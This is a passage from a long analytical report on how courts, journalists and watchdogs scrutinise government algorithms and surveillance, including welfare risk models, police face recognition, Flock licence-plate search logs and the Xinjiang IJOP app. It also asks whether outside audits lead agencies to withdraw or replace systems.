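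No client could have discovered the discarded records from a letter or a personal file. But that ruling came four years after the lawsuit began, although interim orders protected many budgets. An agency can also replace its model while a case is running, as France's family benefits fund did. And judges often let lawyers see documents only if they keep them confidential, so the public learns little.

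### Winning without the model

The plaintiffs in *Velesaca v. Decker*, the New York class action over immigration detention, made their case without the formula. They argued that ICE had stopped making the individual decisions the law requires and was detaining almost everyone it arrested. Their main evidence was the FOI data showing that ICE had all but stopped releasing people rated low risk. ICE could not fully explain this by saying it was arresting more dangerous people, because its own risk tool had rated these people low risk. In spring 2020 the judge found that the plaintiffs were likely to win and ordered ICE to stop the practice. The figures could not show how much of the change was due to the altered software rather than the officers, but the plaintiffs didn't have to prove that.

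In February 2020, civil-society organisations and two writers in the Netherlands won a lawsuit over SyRI, a system that linked data from many government agencies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. They won without learning how the system worked, because the state refused to disclose the risk model and its indicators, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour.

The secrecy ended up hurting the state, because the court in The Hague could not check its defence of SyRI. The plaintiffs had challenged the law that authorised the system under the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Once a court finds that a law interferes with private life, the state has to justify the interference. The state said that SyRI was a fairly simple comparison of data and did not learn by itself, but the judges could not verify this. They also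 could not tell whether there were adequate safeguards against discrimination, although the government had used the system in poorer neighbourhoods. They held that the law was too opaque to strike a fair balance and declared it unlawful, without finding that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. The state did not appeal.

### Losing for lack of proof in Gothenburg

A claimant in Sweden lost because of the same kind of secrecy. In 2020, Gothenburg assigned children to schools using a program that measured distances in a straight line, although a wide river runs through the city. Hundreds of children got places at schools that were hard to reach. Charlotta Kronblad, a researcher whose own child was affected, asked an administrative court to review the legality of the placements as a whole.

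She lost because the court expected her to prove that the program had broken the rules, and she had neither its code nor its documentation. The city described the program as a support tool for its staff. According to Kronblad, the court did not examine the code.

Her evidence was arguably better than the SyRI plaintiffs' because she could point to actual children and journeys. But they had challenged a law that the state had to defend, while she had challenged decisions that the court presumed to be lawful. A parent who sued today could cite the Dun & Bradstreet ruling to demand an explanation, and the city could again answer that its staff, not the program, had made the decisions.

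## How do watchdogs monitor police and immigration surveillance in the field?

Most people scanned by police cameras never find out, so they have no letter to take to a charity or decision to challenge in court. Watchdogs can still study the surveillance systems, because cameras stand in public places, police databases log who searches them, and outsiders can sometimes read the code in the apps on officers' phones.

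### Watching live face recognition

In live face recognition, cameras film a street or station while software compares every face with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police are looking for. If the similarity score passes a threshold, officers get an alert and decide whether to stop the person.

An observer on the pavement can count and time the stops, note who the police stop and see whether they let the person go. But only officers see the facial recognition alerts. London's Metropolitan Police reported ten wrong alerts in the year to September 2025. Officers did not stop four of the ten people, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*, so an observer would have missed those errors.

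In 2018 and 2019 the Met let two academics, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, watch six of its trials from the inside. They could confirm only 8 of the 42 alerts they analysed as correct. Uninvited observers have to rely on the police for the number of alerts, but they can record things the police don't count. In Romford in 2019, for example, campaigners watched officers stop a man who had covered his face near the cameras. He was fined £90, but a count of alerts would not include the stop.

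### Two error rates from the same figures

Police and campaigners often quote very different error rates because they divide by different numbers:

wrong alerts per face = wrong alerts / faces scanned

wrong alerts per alert = wrong alerts / (wrong alerts + correct alerts)

The first is nearly the same as the false positive rate, and the second is 100% minus the precision.

Reported results from police facial recognition in Britain vary widely. At Oxford Circus in early 2020, the Met scanned 8,600 faces and got eight alerts, only one of them correct, according to *London's Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people's faces without their consent last week*. In the year to September 2025, the force scanned more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The Met's own *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) credits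 the technology with 962 arrests in that time. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) describes a British Transport Police pilot that produced only one alert, which was wrong.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong alerts per face | Wrong alerts per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, Oxford Circus, 2020 | 8,600 | 1 | 7 | 0.08% | 87.5% |
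| Met, year to September 2025 | over 3 million | at least 962, if each arrest followed a correct alert | 10 | 0.0003% | about 1% at most |
| British Transport Police, 2026 | over 330,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

The last two deployments had the same error rate per face, but nearly all the Met's alerts were correct and the transport police's only alert was wrong. The difference comes from how many people on the watchlist walked past and were recognised. A camera that recognised everyone on the list and wrongly flagged one in 300,000 strangers would produce about ten wrong alerts among three million passers-by. If 1,000 people on the list also walked past, about 1% of the alerts would be wrong, but if only five did, two-thirds would be.

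A passer-by can use the rate per face to judge how likely they are to trigger a wrong alert, and an officer can use the rate per alert to judge how far to trust an alert. Neither rate includes people on the watchlist whom the software missed. The transport police's result could mean that nobody on the watchlist passed through the stations, or that the software failed to recognise those who did.

The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, prefers the first rate. In *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, he called the technology "highly accurate" and cited 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in the previous year. Even a correct alert only means that the person is on the watchlist, and Big Brother Watch pointed out in *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners* that most of the people flagged in the Met's annual report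 were not wanted for arrest.

### Who gets flagged

Eight of the Met's ten wrong alerts involved Black people. The force told the BBC that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. By the usual standard, that is right only if at least 44% of the people scanned were Black. With a smaller share, eight or more out of ten would be surprising if wrong alerts fell on passers-by at random. About 13.5% of Londoners are Black, though the share may be much higher where the police used the cameras. Ten cases are too few to measure how much more often wrong alerts fall on Black people.

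They also don't show its cause. A watchlist with many photographs of Black men gives the software more chances to confuse a Black passer-by with someone on it, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. The Information Commissioner's Office has told forces to test routinely for bias from both the technology and the make-up of their watchlists, according to Sky News' *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* (2026).

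Essex Police paused its facial recognition cameras after academics found that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnic groups, according to Wilding and Booth in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The force had relied on an assessment of a different company's algorithm. If a system recognises Black people on a watchlist more reliably than white people, police will stop a larger share of the Black people they are looking for than of the white people, even if every alert is correct. The force had scanned 2.5 million people before the pause, according to Big Brother Watch. It prepared to start again in March 2026, after a software update and a change of policy.

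South Wales Police officers can choose to photograph someone with a phone and search custody photographs and other databases for the face. Big Brother Watch used an FOI request to obtain the force's 2025 records of these scans, which covered 257 adults and 14 children. The figures were published in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, says 24% of the people scanned were from an ethnic minority, compared with about 7% of the local population and 11% of people arrested. Officers were about four times as likely to scan someone from an ethnic minority as a white person relative to population, and about 2.6 times as likely relative to arrests.

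Arrests are an imperfect comparison because they also depend on whom officers choose to stop. But the gap arises before the software compares any faces, so a test of the algorithm would not find it. The force said the figures raised "concerns about disproportionality" and that it was reviewing its approach.

The police inspectorate has examined facial recognition searches made after an event, for example with a CCTV image. It found that some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead and needs further enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). An outside observer could hardly have discovered this, because investigators review matches at a desk.

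### Mapping licence-plate cameras

Licence-plate cameras photograph every passing car. Software reads the plate and records the time and place, so police can later look up where a car has been. The American company Flock Safety has more than 80,000 of these cameras in 49 states. Its software can also search for a car by colour, make or details such as a roof rack or bumper sticker.

Volunteers report cameras to DeFlock, a website that maps them. Police intelligence centres have monitored DeFlock's events. In October 2025 the map showed 776 devices in Washington state, not all of them made by Flock, according to the UW Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025). The Electronic Frontier Foundation's Atlas of Surveillance listed 75 agencies there with Flock contracts. Together, the two sources show which agencies have cameras and whose streets are watched. San Jose, California,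 has at least 474 cameras, and a lawsuit described by 404 Media alleges that three of them stand on the roads outside an immigration law firm, which anyone can check by going there.

A map is only as complete as its volunteers' walks and drives. It also can't show who searches the data.

### What Flock's search logs show

The search log of one small town that uses Flock's license plate cameras can show what police across the country have been looking for. Each Flock customer has its own network of cameras and can let other agencies search it. When an officer searches thousands of networks at once, the search is recorded in each network's log. The entries have included the officer's name and agency, the time, the number of networks searched, the plate, a case number and a stated reason, but not what the search found.

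Researchers used a public records request to obtain such a log from police in Danville, Illinois, and gave it to journalists. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had made for federal authorities or with a possible immigration focus. The immigration agency ICE had no contract with Flock at the time. The reporters identified the searches by the reasons listed in the log, such as "immigration", "ICE WARRANT" and "ICE+ERO" (the agency's deportation branch), and asked police departments to explain them.

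The count also included the broader term "HSI", according to the magazine Reason. Homeland Security Investigations traditionally pursues crimes such as drug trafficking, so some of those searches may have been unrelated to deportation. By 2025, however, the government had reportedly moved about 90% of HSI's investigators to immigration work. In one case, a police chief could not say what a search marked "immigration violation" had been for.

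In Washington state, the University of Washington's human rights researchers requested logs and sharing settings from 48 agencies. State law restricts police from helping with civil immigration enforcement. The UW Center for Human Rights distinguished three routes by which immigration agents got data anyway:

- At least eight agencies had shared their network directly with the US Border Patrol.
- The Border Patrol had searched the networks of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly allowed it.
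- Local officers had run searches for immigration agents. A user at the Yakima County sheriff's office, for example, twice searched 89 networks and gave the reason as "ICE".

The researchers could not establish the full extent of this access because the records didn't match. Renton's police department had a list of 91 organisations that shared data with it, but its log showed searches across up to 6,511 networks. Some cities refused to release their logs. Sedro-Woolley argued that no record existed because it had never run the report in Flock's software.

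Flock Safety's *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025) called much of the Washington report inaccurate and complained that the researchers had not contacted the company. Flock said that it never shares customers' data without their knowledge or permission, and that it had already removed federal agencies from its national and state search tools. Both accounts may be partly right. A police department could open its cameras to agencies nationwide by ticking one box, and The Independent reported that 75% of customers had joined this national search. A department may have given permission without realising that this included the Border Patrol, but the records did not show who had ticked the box.

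The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) used public records requests to obtain logs of more than 12 million searches, made by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. EFF looked for protest-related words in the stated reasons for the searches and compared the dates with known demonstrations. It found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of protest-related searches, many without naming a crime. Not all of these searches targeted protesters; an officer in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 after a tip about someone planning to harm people at protests.

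In a later analysis, EFF found police using the cameras for minor matters, and 26 agencies had used them for noise complaints. School police in Buford, Georgia, made more than 375 searches to check whether pupils lived in the district, over half of their searches in that period. When EFF asked agencies about their entries, one police chief said that "Employment Background" was a poor choice of words for a search about a possible breach of a protective order. An auditor who only counts keywords will misclassify searches like this one.

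### What the logs miss

An officer can hide the purpose of a search by typing a vague reason. About 20% of the searches in EFF's data had reasons such as "investigation", "suspect" or "query". Senator Ron Wyden used a narrower definition in a letter quoted in *ICE, Secret Service, Navy All Had Access to Flock's Nationwide Network*. In more than 14% of 11.4 million searches, the officer had written only "investigation" and given no case number.

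That is about 1.6 million searches. If one in 400 of them was for immigration enforcement, that would equal the 4,000 immigration searches that journalists found in the Danville log. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but it shows why keyword counts are usually minimums. They are a poor guide to the true total, or to whether searches of one kind are rising. A fall in searches marked "immigration" could mean that officers have started writing something else.

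Officers have a reason to be vague in these logs, because the logs can become public. A Houston-area police intelligence centre advised officers to be "as vague as permissible", according to 404 Media's *Police Told to Be 'as Vague as Permissible'*. Flock gave officers another reason when it responded to the immigration findings with filters that block certain search terms where state law forbids the purpose. A filter stops an officer who honestly types "immigration" but not one who types "investigation", so honest officers may learn to use the vaguer term.

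The logs have also become less informative. Several police departments released them without removing the licence plates, and the website HaveIBeenFlocked made more than 2.3 million plates searchable. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reported that Flock threatened the site and reduced the information in Flock's logs. Since 11 December 2025, logs of searches by outside agencies have left out officers' names and licence plates, according to a police officer quoted in HaveIBeenFlocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*. Officers now choose their reason for a search from a list.

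Flock had grounds to withhold licence plates, because publishing them put people under investigation at risk. But without names or plates, an outsider can't tell when an officer repeatedly looks up the same car. This matters because police officers have used the cameras to follow partners and former partners. Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, cite a Washington Post count of nearly 50 officers charged with or accused of unauthorised searches. Flock could protect privacy and still let outsiders spot repeated searches by replacing each name and plate with a code that stays the same.

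The list of reasons makes entries easier to count, and some officers still choose revealing reasons. 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* reported that a January 2026 log showed 38 searches for "immigration" by Florida's wildlife police. In New York, officers selected "Immigration (civil/administrative)", according to S.T.O.P. and LatinoJustice PRLDEF's *Flock Favors*. The two groups also found patterns suggesting that other officers had hidden immigration searches behind generic labels, but patterns alone can't prove intent.

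In August 2026 Flock announced that police would have to enter a case code before each search, except in emergencies. Departments will also be able to block outside searches for chosen types of offence. Auditors could use the case code to ask for the file behind a search. In *Too Little, Too Late* (2026), EFF expects officers to get around the offence filter easily and argues that police should need a judge's warrant.

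Cameras can alert local police when a car on a "hotlist" passes, and these alerts don't appear in search logs because no one makes a search. ICE alone fills one of these lists, called Immigration Violator. For *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026), EFF requested agencies' settings and received answers from 13. It found that police in Sparks, Nevada, used the Immigration Violator list although their public website names immigration enforcement as a prohibited use. The settings show that a department could receive alerts, but not how many it received or what officers did next.

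### Taking apart a police app from Xinjiang

Nobody could have requested such logs in Xinjiang, the region of western China where the authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Police there use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines data about residents and flags people for officials to investigate. Officials exchange data with it through a phone app.

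In early 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app. It enlisted Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer the app, or take it apart to learn how it works. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) explains that the researchers used the source code to recreate many of the screens that officials would see. They could not recreate some screens because they had no username or password and never connected to the system's servers. Someone already familiar with the app confirmed that the recreated screens looked right.

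An app that collects information has to contain the questions it asks, so examining this one showed what officials were told to record. They had to enter people's blood type and their height to the centimetre. They also had to note whether each person used any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp, and whether the person belonged to one of 36 types of people the authorities considered problematic. Behaviour that counted as suspicious included avoiding the front door and donating to a mosque.

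The central system also sent the app "investigative missions", instructions to look into a particular person. The forms that officials had to complete showed what had prompted a mission, such as a stay abroad that lasted "too long" or someone driving a car registered to another person. Many of these triggers seemed to be simple "if a, then b" rules. Human Rights Watch concluded that the system might be less sophisticated than the authorities had advertised, and that much of what it looked for had no clear link to terrorism.

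Much of the central system remained hidden from the researchers. The app showed that unusual electricity use could lead to an investigation, but not how much electricity counted as unusual or how many people the rule had flagged. The researchers could not tell how far the central system used more complex algorithms to analyse the data, or determine from the app how often a mission ended in detention.

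Even the code the researchers could read was sometimes ambiguous. The app contained face recognition code from Face++, but the code did not work, and Face++ said it had no connection with the IJOP. Another part collected the names and locations of nearby wireless networks, and the researchers could only guess why. Because code shows only what a program can do, auditors need other evidence to learn how officials use it. Human Rights Watch had already interviewed former residents about police checking phones and officials asking intrusive questions, and those interviews supported its findings. However, the version of the app it took apart dated from November 2017, and the authorities could have changed the app by the time the study appeared.

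### The face recognition app used by US immigration officers

Outsiders have learned about Mobile Fortify, the face recognition app revealed by leaked emails in June 2025, mainly from documents. An officer photographs someone with a phone, and the app searches government databases for the face. It returns details including the person's name, date of birth, nationality and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation, according to user manuals seen by 404 Media for *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*.

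A Department of Homeland Security (DHS) privacy document, obtained through a records request, shows that ICE does not let people refuse a scan and keeps the photographs for 15 years, even those of US citizens, according to 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*. Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* describes a second privacy document, which covers a version for local police who work with ICE. That version reportedly displays only an instruction to release the person or contact ICE. Just Futures Law's *Mobile Fortify* (2026) notes that it is unclear which police departments use it, if any.

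The department's official AI inventory listed NEC as the app's supplier in January 2026, according to *Mobile Fortify* on Kris Yotam's wiki. This was seven months after the app became public, and the leaks had not revealed the supplier. MEAWW's *ICE turns to Border Patrol's mobile facial recognition tech* (2026) reported that officials have also confirmed that officers used the app more than 100,000 times.

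The manuals refer to 200 million images, but Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports, based on federal records, that the databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion. Every extra photograph searched is another chance of a wrong match. If the software confused two strangers once in a billion comparisons, a search of 200 million photographs would produce at least one wrong match for about 18% of people who aren't in the database, and a search of 1.2 billion would do so for about 70%. The error rate is invented, and the calculation is simplified because the databases contain many pictures of the same people, a search may cover only part of the databases, and DHS can require a higher similarity score for a match.

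None of these documents shows the app's real error rate, how it differs by skin colour, or how many of the 100,000 uses led to a detention. The privacy group EPIC cites reports that ICE can treat a match as definitive proof of someone's immigration status even when other evidence contradicts it. If officers do that, they may never record a wrong match as an error. Just Futures Law links to a report that the app misidentified the same woman twice, which shows that it can fail but not how often.

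## Do outside audits change what governments do?

Governments have dropped several systems that watchdogs criticised, but sometimes they did so before the audit came out, and sometimes they gave a different reason. Crediting an audit with the result requires knowing what the agency would have done without it, and agencies seldom explain their decisions well enough for outsiders to tell.

### Sixty-one cancelled systems

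The broadest collection of cases is *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), from the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University. Mostly during 2020, the lab asked researchers and civil-society groups for examples of automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled, and searched news reports and government documents for others. It found 61 cases, 33 of them in North America, and studied 12 in more depth.

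In 18 of the 61 cases, a ban or moratorium, often on police use of face recognition, came before any known use. Another 12 systems ended during development or after a pilot. Agencies were already using the other 31. Of those 31 cancellations, 17 came after critical media coverage and 18 after a government review or legal challenge.

The researchers also recorded why each system ended. Most cases had more than one reason, so the numbers add up to more than 61.

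| Reason recorded | Cases |
|---|---|
| Agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company withdrew the product | 3 |

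"Legal action" here includes legislation, and nine of the 19 cases were city councils passing bans on face recognition or predictive policing. Public authorities or commissioners brought three of the remaining ten, which leaves about seven brought by affected people and civil-society groups.

The table suggests that more projects end because of doubts about whether a system works than because of doubts about its fairness. An auditor who can show that a model barely beats random selection may therefore have a better chance of stopping it than one who shows only a disparity. But the pattern may be partly because agencies find it easier to admit that a product worked poorly than that it discriminated.

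The larger problem is that the sample contains only cancelled systems, so the study can't show whether bad press makes cancellation more likely. Critical media coverage preceded 24 of the 61 cancellations (39%), but nobody knows how many surviving systems had critical coverage too. Suppose governments ran 1,000 systems and cancelled 61. If about 370 of the other 939 had also received critical coverage, the press made no difference, since agencies cancelled about 6% of systems with or without it. If only 20 had, agencies cancelled more than half of the criticised systems and about 4% of the rest.

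The search method probably also overstates the role of outsiders. A system that an agency switched off without reporters or campaigners noticing would be unlikely to appear in news searches or campaigners' recollections. Redden and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete and say they wanted to know what was easy to find in public.

### Which audits lead to action

Birhane and colleagues started with audits and looked for their consequences. They collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and reviewed the work of selected newsrooms, campaign groups, law firms, consultancies and regulators.

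Birhane and colleagues judged audits by journalists the most effective. Audits by ProPublica and The Markup led to new regulation, lawsuits and the end of some tools, including an American algorithm for allocating livers that favoured rich, urban patients. Civil-society groups also got results, often through the courts. The effects of academic audits were usually unclear at publication and sometimes appeared years later. Birhane and colleagues think one reason is that academics rarely attach a demand to their findings. The word "accountability" appears in only 14% of the abstracts of academic audits of products, models and algorithms.

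According to this review, audits have more effect when auditors name a specific target and say what it should do. Which target they choose, what they demand and how they publicise the result matter more than whether they work inside or outside the organisation.

The review offers useful advice but weak evidence that outside audits change what governments do. It looked at ProPublica and The Markup, two of the most prominent newsrooms in the field, partly because their audits had consequences. A review of less famous outlets might have found much less impact. It also counted media coverage as an impact. Many of its examples concern companies, which can lose customers, whereas a welfare agency's claimants have nowhere else to go.

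### Rotterdam had already stopped

Rotterdam appears to have stopped using its welfare model before Lighthouse Reports published its investigation in March 2023, although people often cite the case as a success for outside auditors. Van Schie and colleagues, for example, write that the city discontinued the model in 2023 after the investigation. But Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients* gives February 2022 as the end date, and the city has told its council that it last used the algorithm in 2021.

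The earlier criticism came from the city's own audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, which is part of the state. In its 2021 report, *gekleurde technologie*, the office said that nobody had overall responsibility for the city's algorithms and that recipients could not see what part the welfare model played in their selection. It also warned that low literacy was a proxy variable that could bias the results. The city accepted all six of the office's recommendations. The version of the reporters' story on 1619 Education, a teaching site, attributes the pause to findings by government-backed auditors.

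The reporters may have had more influence on Rotterdam's decision to pause work on a new model. The city told the council about the pause in June 2023, three months after the investigation appeared. According to the register, the city could not rule out bias through information related to origin, such as language skills. That was one of the investigation's main findings, but it was also one of the audit office's, and the Dutch privacy regulator was also asking questions that summer. In its answers to a council member, *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023), the city cites its openness towards Lighthouse but doesn't say that the reporters changed its mind.

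### Sweden gave another reason

The link between an audit and a withdrawal is easier to trace in Sweden. The reporters published their findings about the parental-benefit model on 27 November 2024. The data protection authority (IMY) opened an inquiry on 19 June 2025. Its letter to the Social Insurance Agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), cites the Lighthouse article as one of the reasons for the inquiry and attaches a copy.

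The regulator wrote to ask what data the agency used, about whom, and whether it had assessed the risks. The agency replied on 5 September, two weeks after the deadline. It said it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier, which was about six weeks after the regulator's letter arrived. An inspectorate had criticised the same model in 2018, but the agency rejected the criticism and kept using the model for seven years.

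The agency didn't credit the reporters or the regulator. It told Computer Weekly that it had stopped to assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act, and that it had no plans to resume because it now receives absence data from employers. Both reasons are plausible, but the inquiry better explains why the agency acted that summer. The Act's main duties for such systems were still at least a year away, although its ban on certain kinds of social scoring already applied.

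The agency also avoided a ruling by withdrawing the model. The regulator, IMY, had warned that it could issue a reprimand, order changes or impose a fine, but it closed the case in November 2025 because the processing it had meant to examine had ended. IMY did not decide whether the model had been lawful, so people wrongly flagged by the model had no finding to use in a claim, and other agencies had no precedent.

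The government is still interested in using personal data to combat incorrect payments. In July 2026 it appointed an investigator to review how agencies may use such data for this purpose, according to Regeringskansliet's *Utredning ska se över myndigheters möjligheter att motverka felaktiga utbetalningar* (2026). The review could lead to wider powers, better safeguards or both.

### Britain replaced its visa tool

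The Home Office used a "streaming tool" to sort visa applications by risk. In June 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), represented by the legal nonprofit Foxglove, asked the High Court to declare the tool unlawful. JCWI argued that it discriminated by nationality, in breach of the Equality Act, and was irrational, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) reports.

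The case never reached a hearing. On 3 August the government's lawyers wrote that the department would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* presents this as a surrender. The government's letter, quoted by Computer Weekly, says the redesign "does not mean" that the minister accepts the allegations. As in Sweden, there was no ruling. But here the department agreed to stop using the tool within two months of the lawsuit, in a letter to the people who had sued, so it is hard to doubt that the challenge caused the decision.

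The Home Office promised equality and data protection assessments and a new design by 30 October 2020, according to Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm*. The replacement sorts applications by their likely complexity. More than two years later, inspectors still described an "interim" solution in ICIBI's *An inspection of visit visa operations December 2022 to January 2023*. The chief inspector found it mostly worked well, according to the immigration-law site EIN. Since April 2025, the Home Office has used a similar routing process for refugees' relatives, under the guidance *Complexity application routing solution* (2025).

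The lawsuit ended the department's old method of sorting applicants, and the department adopted a new one. The new method may well be better, but to find out, an auditor would need to know how nationality affects the complexity rating and whether people in the slower queue are refused more often. In 2024 a minister told parliament that neither the old tool nor the new one used AI, in an answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Visas* (2024). A watchdog that looked only for systems the government called AI would have missed both.

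### Withdrawal, replacement and compensation

Withdrawing a system stops it from flagging people but doesn't change their past cases. A replacement may be fairer, or it may do the same thing under a new name. Neither step compensates the people the old system harmed. The cases below had very different outcomes.

| System | Outside pressure | What the government did | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
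| Rotterdam welfare model | Reporters' audit, 2023 | Withdrew it before publication, later halted a successor | Could not rule out bias |
| Swedish parental-benefit model | Reporters' audit, 2024 | Withdrew it during a regulator's inquiry, 2025 | To check EU rules; had better data |
| British visa-streaming tool | Lawsuit, 2020 | Replaced it | Redesign, without accepting the claims |
| French family-benefits score | Lawsuit, 2024 | Introduced a new version, 2026 | Defends its use of income-related data |
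| British model for benefit advances | Release of its fairness analysis, 2024 | Kept it | A human makes the final decision |
| New York City chatbot | Reporters' test, 2024 | Added a warning, then took it offline by 2026 | At first, that it had helped thousands |
| Dutch student-grant checks | Journalists' reports, 2023 | Stopped using the algorithm and compensated students | Accepted that the checks had discriminated |

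Compensation is the rarest result. After the bias study of student-grant checks, the Dutch government set aside about 61 million euros in 2024 to repay more than 10,000 current and former students. The redress scheme for the childcare benefits scandal was far larger, but it followed years of work by parents, lawyers, journalists and members of parliament. Nobody outside the state had audited the model involved before the cabinet fell.

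Australia's "robodebt" scheme also led to large payments. It compared benefit records with tax data, demanded repayment of debts that many people did not owe, and left them to prove that they did not owe the money. Redden and colleagues describe how it ran for nearly four years despite critical reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. The government agreed in 2020 to refund more than A$700 million and to pay A$112 million to settle a class action. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

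In all three cases, people had lost a calculable amount of money through a withdrawn grant or a false debt. People who were investigated but kept their benefits have a much harder time claiming compensation. Rotterdam told its council that it had not wrongly labelled anyone a fraudster, because an interview triggered by the model was a routine review. The Swedish agency also denied that being flagged put anyone at a disadvantage. If an agency sees no harm in flagging someone, it has no reason to offer compensation, however many false positives an auditor finds.

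### What an audit costs

For the investigation that included Rotterdam, Lighthouse Reports spent two years sending requests to public bodies in a dozen countries and appealing in almost all of them. It then worked with the magazine WIRED for six months to turn the findings into four articles.

An agency can usually keep its system running while outsiders wait. In Sweden, nearly four years passed between the reporters' first request and the withdrawal. If the model kept flagging people at its 2017 rate, it flagged about 19,000 more while the reporters were trying to examine it.

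Outside auditors also need funding. Birhane and colleagues note that the newsrooms they studied depend on foundations and private donors. A funder that wants results within a year has little reason to support a project that may spend three years in appeals, and a newsroom that loses its grant halfway through has nothing to publish. Some tests cost little, such as the $12.33 search of Congress members' faces, but they work only when the public has access to the product.

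### Pressure on the people who look

Agencies and vendors can make an audit more expensive or more frightening without disputing its findings. Governments can do this by tightening freedom of information (FOI) law. In September 2025 the Australian government introduced a bill to charge fees for many FOI requests, ban anonymous ones and let agencies refuse any that would take more than 40 hours. It argued that automated and abusive requests were taking up officials' time. That is a real problem, but a request for a model's test results can easily take 40 hours, and whistleblowers and frightened claimants have good reasons not to give their names.

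Vendors have used legal threats. In January 2025 Flock Safety sent the founder of the camera map DeFlock a letter accusing him of infringing its trademark. The Electronic Frontier Foundation defended him, and he refused to change the site's name. Flock's later threats against HaveIBeenFlocked had a stronger basis, since that site exposed people under investigation. A volunteer who gets such a letter still needs a lawyer to know whether the threat is serious.

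People who document immigration raids in the United States face pressure from the government. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, after the Justice Department demanded it, saying the app put agents at risk. Apple also removed Eyes Up, which stored videos of agents' conduct, although an archive of past events is far less useful for finding an agent than a live map.

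On 24 July 2026 the privacy group EPIC and three legal observers, Nicole Cleland, Jacquelyn Ivey and Anna Walker, sued DHS and ICE. They allege that the government secretly collects and keeps personal information about people who monitor ICE operations. They argue that this violates federal privacy law and threatens free speech and association (Wilkins, 2026, *Advocates Sue Trump Administration Over Secret Dossiers on ICE Watchers*).

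These are allegations, and DHS had denied a related one. In January 2026, after an agent in Maine told an observer that her details were going into a database, a spokesperson said the department ran no database of "domestic terrorists" but did monitor and investigate threats, assaults and obstruction directed at its officers. This denial is narrower than the lawsuit's claim, because the department could keep files on observers without a database of "domestic terrorists". Officials have also defined threats to officers broadly. In July 2025 Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, included videotaping agents among her examples of violence against them.

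In a separate lawsuit, the ACLU and the MacArthur Justice Center accuse DHS of unlawfully withholding documents about retaliation against people who film federal agents, according to Law360's *ACLU Demands DHS Info On Filming Feds' Retaliation Policies*. Whatever the courts decide, the fear of ending up in a file can discourage observers. Field observation, pooled files and witness interviews all depend on volunteers, so they are easier to suppress than an analysis of records that a newsroom already holds.

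### Can an audit make a system look acceptable?

Some critics think audits can do harm even when the auditors are competent and the agency responds. A fairness audit tests whether a system treats groups equally. An agency that passes, or that fixes any disparity found, can then present the system as approved, although nobody asked whether the system should score people at all. Birhane and colleagues cite critics who call this "audit washing".

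HireVue, a company that sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit of its tools and set the scope itself. Critics accused it of misrepresenting the results. HireVue stopped using facial analysis only after EPIC complained to the US Federal Trade Commission.

An outside auditor controls the scope and can't be hired to give a clean result, so this kind of misuse is less likely. The objection still has merit, because the agency chooses which finding to act on. After the finding of racial bias, for example, Essex Police prepared to resume live face recognition with updated software, which didn't help people who object to scanning every passer-by. Similarly, councils adopted many of the American bans partly because the software was inaccurate, and that argument gets weaker as the software improves.

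In Amsterdam, a council representing welfare recipients opposed the Smart Check model outright while the city was working to make it fair. If the corrected model had performed well in the pilot, the city would have had a strong argument for overruling the council.

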